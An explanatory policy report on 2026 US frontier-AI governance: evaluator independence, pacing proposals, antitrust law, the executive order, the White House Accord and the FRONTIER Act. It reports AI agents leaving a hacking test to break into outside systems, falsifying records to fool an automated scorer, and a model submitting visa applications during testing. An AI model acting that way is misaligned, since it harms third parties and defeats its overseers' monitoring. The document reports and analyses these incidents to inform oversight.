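Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from the work.

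Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. This addresses the concern about ownership but not those about careers, friendships and revocable access. METR's disagreement over the threshold is evidence that its staff can still criticize Anthropic, but not that they could make it change course, because nothing in Amodei's description lets an evaluator stop a training run. A law could set the evaluators' access and powers. Amodei has called for governments to require other companies to follow, which suggests that he does not expect voluntary adoption to be enough.

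### How did the other companies respond?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered within a day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, and he committed to the first step by promising to give independent evaluators the same employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted only "Dario is right", which did not commit xAI to anything. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports both answers.

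There is less evidence for Google DeepMind. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a critical blog post, lists its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, among those who agreed with Amodei within hours. A Google researcher who signed the July statement had already said that Hassabis publicly supported being able to slow down. Neither source mentions a promise to admit embedded evaluators.

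At Meta, support came from individual employees. Zhao, writing in a personal capacity in July, said AI was "progressing at a rate that our society might not be ready for". Reuters lists Google and Meta among the signatories of the White House Accord, who pledged later in September to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

On September 21, OpenAI followed with *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which called for national and international standards that fit together, common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead. The same document lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. OpenAI wants to use that system to work on alignment and to keep people involved in the process of self-improvement. But an automated researcher is also the main reason people give for slowing down, so OpenAI's plan depends on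 the safety work keeping up with the acceleration.

On November 30, OpenAI published a more ambitious text, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

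OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words, or pieces of words, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. One that always gave it one in five would have a perplexity of 5, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is cheap to calculate and hard to dispute if everyone uses the same unpublished text.

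Perplexity is a less convincing measure of danger. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to complete tasks, which can make it a much better hacker without making it better at prediction. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face had extra training in persistence and teamwork, and its perplexity score might have reflected little of that training. The score may work better as an early sign of a large jump in general ability, used alongside tests of particular skills.

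Constantin points out that OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to developers that didn't. In the two-company game, whether pacing is either company's best choice depends on these details.

### Would it be legal?

The same payoff table could describe two cement makers. Both earn more if they both limit production to keep prices high, but each is tempted to cheat by producing more. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to limit production in this way, so an agreement between AI developers to hold back their products looks suspicious from the start.

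Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms (the "rule of reason"). Courts condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

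How much legal risk the companies would run depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the developer has dealt with the danger and met defined safety thresholds. There are several ways to set this up:

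- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. The antitrust risk is small because there is no agreement, but a company that pauses alone achieves little.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
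- The companies sign a formal agreement with one another. This is the riskiest version, because a court could treat it as a plain limit on output.

Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties make a pause work, but they are also the features most likely to cause legal trouble, because they are all evidence that an agreement exists.

A safety motive might not protect developers from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the defense as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about a catastrophic risk that falls mainly on people outside the market, but a company that relied on this would face years of litigation and possibly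 triple damages.

Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that competitors can talk about safety. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. The waiver would let companies compare tests and incidents, but it might not cover a binding limit on progress. A promise by federal officials not to sue would not stop state attorneys general from bringing their own cases.

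Felstead suggests two better solutions. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which had already opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could publish guidance on when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. The cleaner solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. This would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. In June, Felstead saw no sign that such a law was imminent, but some bills introduced since then contain pacing powers.

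An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe, where they also do business. Constantin reports that the EU abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004, and that its only informal protection for standards that competitors set together applies to sustainability.

Some antitrust advocates oppose any exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, because a few companies already dominate much of the industry. Their concern is serious because executives who meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices, customers or how to keep out a new rival. A legal duty to pace would avoid most of this danger, since the companies would not need to negotiate the limit with each other.

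### How could the government pace American companies?

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out four methods of pacing US frontier AI development in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, and they describe their ideas as tentative, the product of less than a week's work. They think that the US government could impose pacing right away with little preparation, but that more preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

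| Method | What companies would have to do | Suggested figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, including internal ones | All computing power goes to serving outside customers | Useful only as a stopgap |
| Computing quotas | Reserve minimum shares for customers and for published safety research | 70% and 25% | Limits computing power, not capability itself |
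| Age limit | Use only older models to automate AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must tell AI research from other work |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the estimated risk below a set level | Less than 1% existential risk per month | Relies on subjective estimates |

The pause is simplest to enforce, because an auditor only has to check that a company's chips are answering customers' requests. Under the quotas, a company with 100,000 chips would use at least 70,000 to serve customers and at least 25,000 for safety research, leaving at most 5,000 for everything else, including training better models. The company could still earn money from its existing products, so the rule would cost it less than it first appears.

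Someone must decide what counts as safety research, and companies would have a reason to stretch the definition. Lifland and colleagues propose requiring companies to publish, with limited exceptions, all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then be giving its methods to competitors.

Progress could still speed up under the quotas. A better training method could get more out of the same 5,000 chips, and a company that doubled its total number of chips would also double the number that makes up 5%. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure capabilities regularly, for example with an index that combines many tests, and adjust the quotas accordingly.

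The age limit targets recursive self-improvement more directly. If a model finished training on January 1, its developer could not use it to automate AI research until October 1. Each model would therefore take longer to contribute to its successor, and outsiders would have nine months to find its faults first. The limit would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. Lifland and colleagues recommend using either the quotas or the age limit, not both.

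Lifland and colleagues consider the risk ceiling the best system in principle. A developer could advance quickly if it had a convincing case that its models were safe, and would gain by switching to a safer training method even if that method were ten times less efficient. But the ceiling would be hard to use. The suggested limit of 1% a month compounds to about 11% a year (1 − 0.99¹²), which few people would call safe. A limit of 1% a year would require assessors to distinguish monthly risks of less than a tenth of a percent, which no test can do today. They acknowledge that because the risk estimates would be subjective, this method would also be the most exposed to an incompetent or malicious government.

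The computing quotas look like the most practical starting point, because auditors can count chips more reliably than they can estimate the probability of disaster. Lifland and colleagues argue that pacing American companies alone would also slow Chinese ones somewhat, since Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal.

### Are the companies serving themselves?

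Anthropic would gain from some forms of pacing. In September it was preparing to sell shares to the public and, according to Karpf, was winning the AI race. He argues that Amodei supports regulation only when it gives Anthropic an advantage, such as rules that would make competitors adopt tests it already uses. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, similarly objects that a person with so much money at stake should not dominate the debate over AI regulation.

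Anthropic replies that its proposals put the heaviest burdens on companies like itself. In a post on X archived by The Code, the company's side points out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, spares smaller developers most of its duties. Anthropic has also argued that governments should test frontier models more strictly than weaker ones. The pacing it prefers would slow the very best models and let companies that are catching up continue.

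That is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush small competitors, but whether pacing would protect the leaders from one another depends on the method. A common ceiling on capability lets the second-place company catch up, while quotas that take the same percentage from everyone leave the company with the most chips ahead and could make its lead last longer. Legislators can therefore judge a proposal by how it would affect the ranking of companies, without settling whether its supporters are sincere.

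The other charge is that these warnings are hype. Trent describes existential risk as Anthropic's marketing department, because warning that a product could destroy the world also advertises its power. But he mentions Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned days before Amodei's essay and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Someone who quits over the danger has little reason to promote the company's products.

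Outside evidence counts for more than motives, because sincere people can be wrong. Hugging Face and outside investigators both documented the July attack, so it was not a marketing story. METR's judgment that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe counts against the most alarming claims about those models. It is weaker evidence about Amodei's forecast, which concerns more capable agents.

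## What can the White House require, and what have companies agreed to?

In early December 2026 the White House could not require AI companies to admit outside evaluators, because Congress had passed no law giving it that power. Amodei had called on governments to impose this requirement on other companies because Anthropic could not. President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to submit models for testing, and six companies had signed an accord promising to check themselves. The government's firmest actions that year relied on older export and consumer protection laws.

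### The executive order of June 2

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can bind a private company only where the Constitution or Congress has given the president that power. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places duties on agencies but not on AI developers. The administration had shelved a prior draft after officials and companies raised concerns about its effect on innovation, according to the consulting firm EY. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the administration asked developers for 90 days of access to a model before release in an earlier draft, and for up to 30 days in the final order.

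The order applies to "covered frontier models", which it defines by their hacking ability rather than by how much computation went into training them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, sets the threshold using classified tests. A fairly small model would count if it were very good at hacking. The order does not cover models below the threshold, even if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations or could help someone make a biological weapon.

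A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, this period comes before the release to partners, which normally precedes the public release, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. If a company planned to release a model to partners on October 1 and to the public on November 1, government access could begin on September 1, two months before the public release.

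The order made the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly responsible for building this process. It does not mention CAISI, although the administration had announced on May 5 that CAISI would get early access to several developers' models. The three agencies only have to consult CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Breaking Defense reported the shift under the headline *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The shift matters to outsiders because CAISI sometimes publishes its findings, as it did for Kimi K3, while the NSA's benchmark is classified.

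The order contains no procedure for a government objection, so it lets a developer release a model even after an agency has tested it and warned the developer about it. Section 3(c) rules out using the review process to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

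Other parts of the order concern fixing software flaws, which has been slower than finding them. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where the AI industry and critical infrastructure operators would divide up the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them and decide which patches to distribute first. It also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, and this help could matter more to a small hospital than the testing.

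### The August framework

The agencies had until August 1 to turn the order into a working procedure. The White House finalized a framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the White House had still not published it.

The public knows little about the framework beyond what the order announced. Participation is voluntary, developers can offer early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, and the standards for judging those models are classified. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies sent representatives to a meeting about the framework, but the White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which companies take part, how long a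 review lasts or what result would worry the government.

It makes sense to keep the tests themselves secret, because a published set of hacking tasks would give attackers ideas and let developers train a model to score below the threshold. The government could avoid both risks and still publish who makes the decision, how long they have and how a company can contest it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in early August that members of Congress had already criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

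### How has review worked in practice?

The government began restricting models before it had finished designing the review. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, and on June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. In response, Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. It probably had little choice, because US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, and a company with millions of users does not know all their nationalities.

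On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It had not yet lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, even though that version had stronger safeguards. The same day, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration approved. OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). It expected to make the model more widely available within weeks.

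In September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK AI Security Institute until the United States had reviewed them. Officials wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December 1, so the request did not shut it out permanently. Still, such a delay lets the US government test first against a secret benchmark and holds up the institute, which publishes many of its results.

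All these interventions limited who could use or test a model. There is no public sign that a government test led a developer to retrain a model or cancel a release. On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, but it presented the halt as its own decision.

The newsletter Transformer wrote in December that a proposed licensing law would in effect formalize the current approach. The events of June support that description. Officials decided which customers could have GPT-5.6 Sol, which is much like setting the terms of a license. OpenAI could legally have refused, but the government had just forced its main rival's newest models off the market. The government also helps decide who gets Anthropic's most permissive tier of cyber access. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had described the June order as "voluntary in form", but the practice that followed was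 less voluntary.

The written rules fit the description of licensing less well. A licensing system requires government approval before a model's release, but in 2026 developers could release a model unless the government stepped in, as it did three days after Anthropic's models became available. Licensing also normally comes with published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal, none of which the current approach offers in public. A licensing law would therefore make permanent what officials did in June and abandon the June order's promise that review would stay voluntary.

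### What is in the Accord?

On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

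Zuckerberg came up with the idea for the accord after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner and circulated the draft himself, according to reporting collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Huang and administration officials also helped shape it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text, but neither company signed.

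The Accord commits each company to four layers of controls, similar to those large companies use to check their own accounts. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the wording.

The first layer is internal controls. Each company must monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models do not hack or enter computer systems "in unintended ways". That promise responds directly to the year's incidents, which three of the six signatories had disclosed by then. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names the three as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

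These controls apply after release and also during training, which California's transparency reports do not cover. But the signatories did not define a frontier model, agree on a level of capability that should trigger action, or specify what that action would be, such as pausing a training run.

The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal. The Accord does not give the team authority to stop anything, and the summer's events suggest that this authority matters most. OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue after the June alert. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

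The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator. METR's work inside Anthropic would probably satisfy it, but so might a consulting firm's week-long review of company documents. The Accord does not specify what auditors may see, who qualifies as one, how often they must report or whether their findings will be public. Illinois's audit law, by contrast, bars financial ties between auditor and developer and requires the company to publish a summary. Under the Accord, auditors also assess only whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so weak controls that worked as designed would pass.

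The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board of directors. It receives reports from the people who run the controls, the internal team and the outside auditor, and must ensure that the company fixes any problems. This layer has the most potential power because a board can overrule a chief executive, but its power in practice depends on who chooses the directors. Zuckerberg has long controlled most of the shareholder votes at Meta and could replace directors who opposed him. The Accord does not define independence or give the committee the right to delay a model.

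Under this arrangement, the findings go to the company's board. None of the four layers requires a company to tell the government, the public or the victim of a break-in, so OpenAI could have complied fully with the Accord and still kept the Medicare breach to itself for just as long.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. Trump's signature does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law, which only Congress can change.

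### The task force and its deadlines

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee it. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Ruberry (2026) reported on October 4, in *Trump unveils AI task force*, that one of the vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who also heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The other vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief.

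In October the task force went beyond the Accord and told AI companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behavior by their models. It did so after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

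This directive addresses the silence the Accord allows, but no new law backed it. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on October 15 and did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. It has 120 days from the charter's adoption, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI.

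On December 3 the task force met the six companies and agreed on the first dates for carrying out the Accord. The White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
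| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the Accord |

The companies agreed to these deadlines, and the Accord remains "nonbinding", according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The Accord sets no penalty for breaking its terms, and the White House announced none for missing a deadline. A company that missed one would risk bad publicity and the displeasure of an administration that buys AI services and controls exports. The harm to the company would depend on how the administration felt about it at the time.

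The wording also makes some of the deadlines easy to meet. A company can hire an auditor by December 31 without saying when the audit will finish, and it need only "aim" to hold the board meeting. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to minimum "internal standards", which suggests that each company may write its own. Those standards are due a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor, so an auditor who started work on January 1 might have no agreed standard to measure the company against until February.

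### Have the companies accepted responsibility?

David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, said after the signing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. He has a point, since the signatories signed a statement that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and they promised to act whether or not a law required it.

The Accord may also produce results sooner than legislation. The signatories are due to hire auditors by the end of 2026, while the only state law that requires outside audits does so from 2028. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the Accord as a balance between regulation and room for innovation, including innovation that makes models safer.

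Critics reply that a company accepting responsibility means little if nobody else can enforce it. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports these views and adds that the companies were already doing some of what they promised.

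Trump did not dispute the critics' description. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters.

The record of 2026 supports the critics on one important point. The companies' main failures were not noticing what their agents were doing and being slow to tell the people affected. Internal controls may help them notice more, and an auditor could catch controls that are not followed in practice. The Accord, however, has no provision on telling those affected, and the task force had to follow it with a directive within two weeks of the signing. Sacks can fairly say that the companies have accepted responsibility for preventing harm, but the only outside judge they have accepted of whether they have done so is an auditor they choose and pay.

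Amodei called the Accord only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words about the text he had drafted. They may have different next steps in mind. The Accord includes a weaker version of the embedded evaluators in Amodei's own plan and omits the plan's limits on the pace of progress. On the day of the signing, Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, so it is doubtful that he sees limiting the pace as the next step.

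By early December the task force had added dates and a demand for notification, so the Accord has proved to be a modest start. The task force has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, which may be the next sign of how far the administration will go. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Sacks, who seems to be the official most satisfied with the Accord, was co-leading the council in June, so he may help decide whether the Accord is enough.

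### What can existing law compel?

Export controls have had the quickest effect, as Anthropic found in June. They can cut off a model's users overnight, but they exist to keep technology from foreigners. They are a clumsy way to deal with a model that might escape from its developer, because they don't change how the developer tests it.

Criminal law covers computer break-ins regardless of their source. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to enter computers illegally. It does not make it easier to prove intent against a developer whose agents attacked someone without being asked to.

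The FTC can make a company answer questions, a power that neither the Accord nor the June order gives any official. It enforces a long-standing ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and in mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in the month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to comply, and a company that defies the order can be penalized for contempt.

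The FTC could get the documents more easily than it could win a case. To prove deception, it would have to show that a company misled customers about something that mattered to their decisions, for example by advertising safeguards that it knew did not work. To prove unfairness, it would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that wider benefits did not outweigh. The attack on Hugging Face would not easily meet that standard, because the known damage was limited and fell mainly on another company.

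The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, but it can obtain an order about the company's future conduct and seek fines if the company breaks it. In 2012 such an order required Facebook, now Meta, to have outsiders assess its privacy program every two years for 20 years. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order. A similar order against an AI developer could legally require the outside auditor promised in the Accord.

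The FTC may be able to act against companies that misrepresent their compliance with the Accord. It has brought deception cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programs, and the same reasoning could apply if an AI company told customers that an independent auditor was checking its models when none was. The risk is more than theoretical because Ferguson, who helps oversee the companies' voluntary deadlines, also heads the FTC, which is investigating two of them. His dual role gives companies more reason to meet the deadlines, but it also makes it harder for them to refuse requests that are supposed to be voluntary.

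Anthropic has said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models, Axios reported. But the FTC can act only on a misleading claim or a likely injury to consumers. It has no general power to make developers submit their models for testing, or to block a model's release until it passes.

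## What did Congress propose first, and would it override state law?

Only Congress can give a federal official general power to inspect frontier models or block their release. Between June and September 2026, members of both parties wrote several bills that would have granted some of that power. The two most detailed came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Both included preemption clauses, under which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. California's law was already in force in June, and New York's and Illinois's were soon to follow, so these clauses would determine whether federal rules added to the state laws or replaced them.

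### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on June 4, two days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. It was a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill. Its 269 pages covered jobs, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described the frontier-model rules as the most important part for many AI companies.

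Most of those rules followed California's. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defined a frontier developer as a company that had trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $50 million the year before. Such a developer would have to publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days. A developer with revenue above $500 million would also have to publish and follow a safety framework. An employee fired for reporting a violation could win reinstatement and double back pay.

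The draft went further than California on outside checks. Twice a year, large developers would have to bring in an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by CAISI. Like Illinois's auditors, these organizations would check whether a company does what it has promised, but they would also judge whether the promises were good enough to control the risk.

The draft would have written CAISI into law and authorized $100 million a year for it in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have had to provide the money separately. CAISI's testing would have stayed voluntary, and no government body could have used information a company gave CAISI to regulate the activity described in that information. This restriction might have made companies more willing to share information, but it could also have left officials unable to act on the most worrying things they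 learned.

In exchange for these federal duties, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. The timing favored developers, because states would have had to stop enforcing their rules on model development the day the bill became law, while companies would have had a year to publish their frameworks and hire their auditors. The federal duties and the preemption clause would both have expired three years after the bill became law, unless Congress renewed them.

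DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists four other House supporters of the draft, two from each party. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups also objected, but it called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House, by contrast, had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The sponsors never introduced the draft in this form.

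### The FRONTIER Act

They rewrote it as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. They announced it on July 21, the day OpenAI told the public that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They introduced it two days later as H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In early September, LegiScan listed no further action. The sponsors later produced a revised version.

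The July bill dropped the whistleblower protections, the money for CAISI, and the chapters on jobs and research. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules, receive the reports and license the verifiers. Registration fees were the only funding the bill authorized for this work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tier below.

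| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in the past 36 months | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, summaries of risks from internal use |
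| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in the past 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Because the bill adds up three years of revenue, a company needs to average only about $17 million a year to meet the revenue test for a large developer, far less than the $500 million in the state laws. But it must also have spent at least $1 billion. This tier would therefore include a well-funded laboratory with few customers and exclude a company with strong sales that had trained a frontier model cheaply. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defended the spending test, saying it lets smaller innovators build new technologies without unnecessary paperwork.

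The under secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made dangerous models cheaper to train, only Congress could bring their developers into the higher tiers.

The safety frameworks would be stricter than California's in one respect. California lets companies decide most of what their frameworks contain, while the under secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements and would review them every year. The required topics and the regular summaries of risks from internal use would be similar to California's.

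A large developer would have to register its owners, offices and contacts before developing or operating a frontier model. The under secretary would publish the list of registered companies. The system would work more like a company register than a license, because no one would have to judge a model safe before a company could register. Officials would mainly use it to find out whom to call when something went wrong.

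Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million, and every day would count as a separate violation, so a company that reported an incident 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day. Unlike California's law, the bill would also let the government fine smaller frontier developers for failing to report an incident.

### Would OpenAI have had to report the July attack?

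A frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The four kinds of event that would trigger a report closely resemble California's, but the bill drops California's requirement of death or bodily injury from two of them.

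| Trigger in the FRONTIER Act | Does California also require death or injury? | Did the attack on Hugging Face meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Yes | Only if the agents reached weights on the machines they took over |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, but the harm must itself be catastrophic | No |
| Loss of control of a model | Yes | Probably |
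| A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | No | Arguable |

"Loss of control" is the best fit, because the agents acted outside the test for days before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening. The bill doesn't define the phrase, and OpenAI could have replied that it never lost control because it could stop the agents by ending the test. But that ability was a weak form of control while nobody there knew to use it.

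The deception trigger is harder to apply. The agents falsified records mainly to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI would have disputed whether the scorer was part of its "controls or monitoring" and whether the behavior made a catastrophe materially more likely. The exception for tests designed to draw out deception would probably not have helped the company, because ExploitGym tested hacking.

When the 72 hours began would have mattered more than the choice of trigger. If the June 27 alert gave staff enough reason to suspect a loss of control, OpenAI's report would have been due on June 30, eleven days before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. If the 72 hours started only when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, on July 20, the report would have been due on July 23, after OpenAI had already told Hugging Face and the public.

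The bill would keep the reports confidential, although Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored it, called the July attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The under secretary would give Congress only anonymous, combined information about the reports once a year, starting in 2028, and the developer would not have to notify the victim. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12. If the breach counted as a loss of control, the bill would have required a report to the US government by August 15, but it would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

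The deadline also does nothing about incidents a developer hasn't noticed, and the bill has no general requirement to search old records for them.

### Two kinds of outside check

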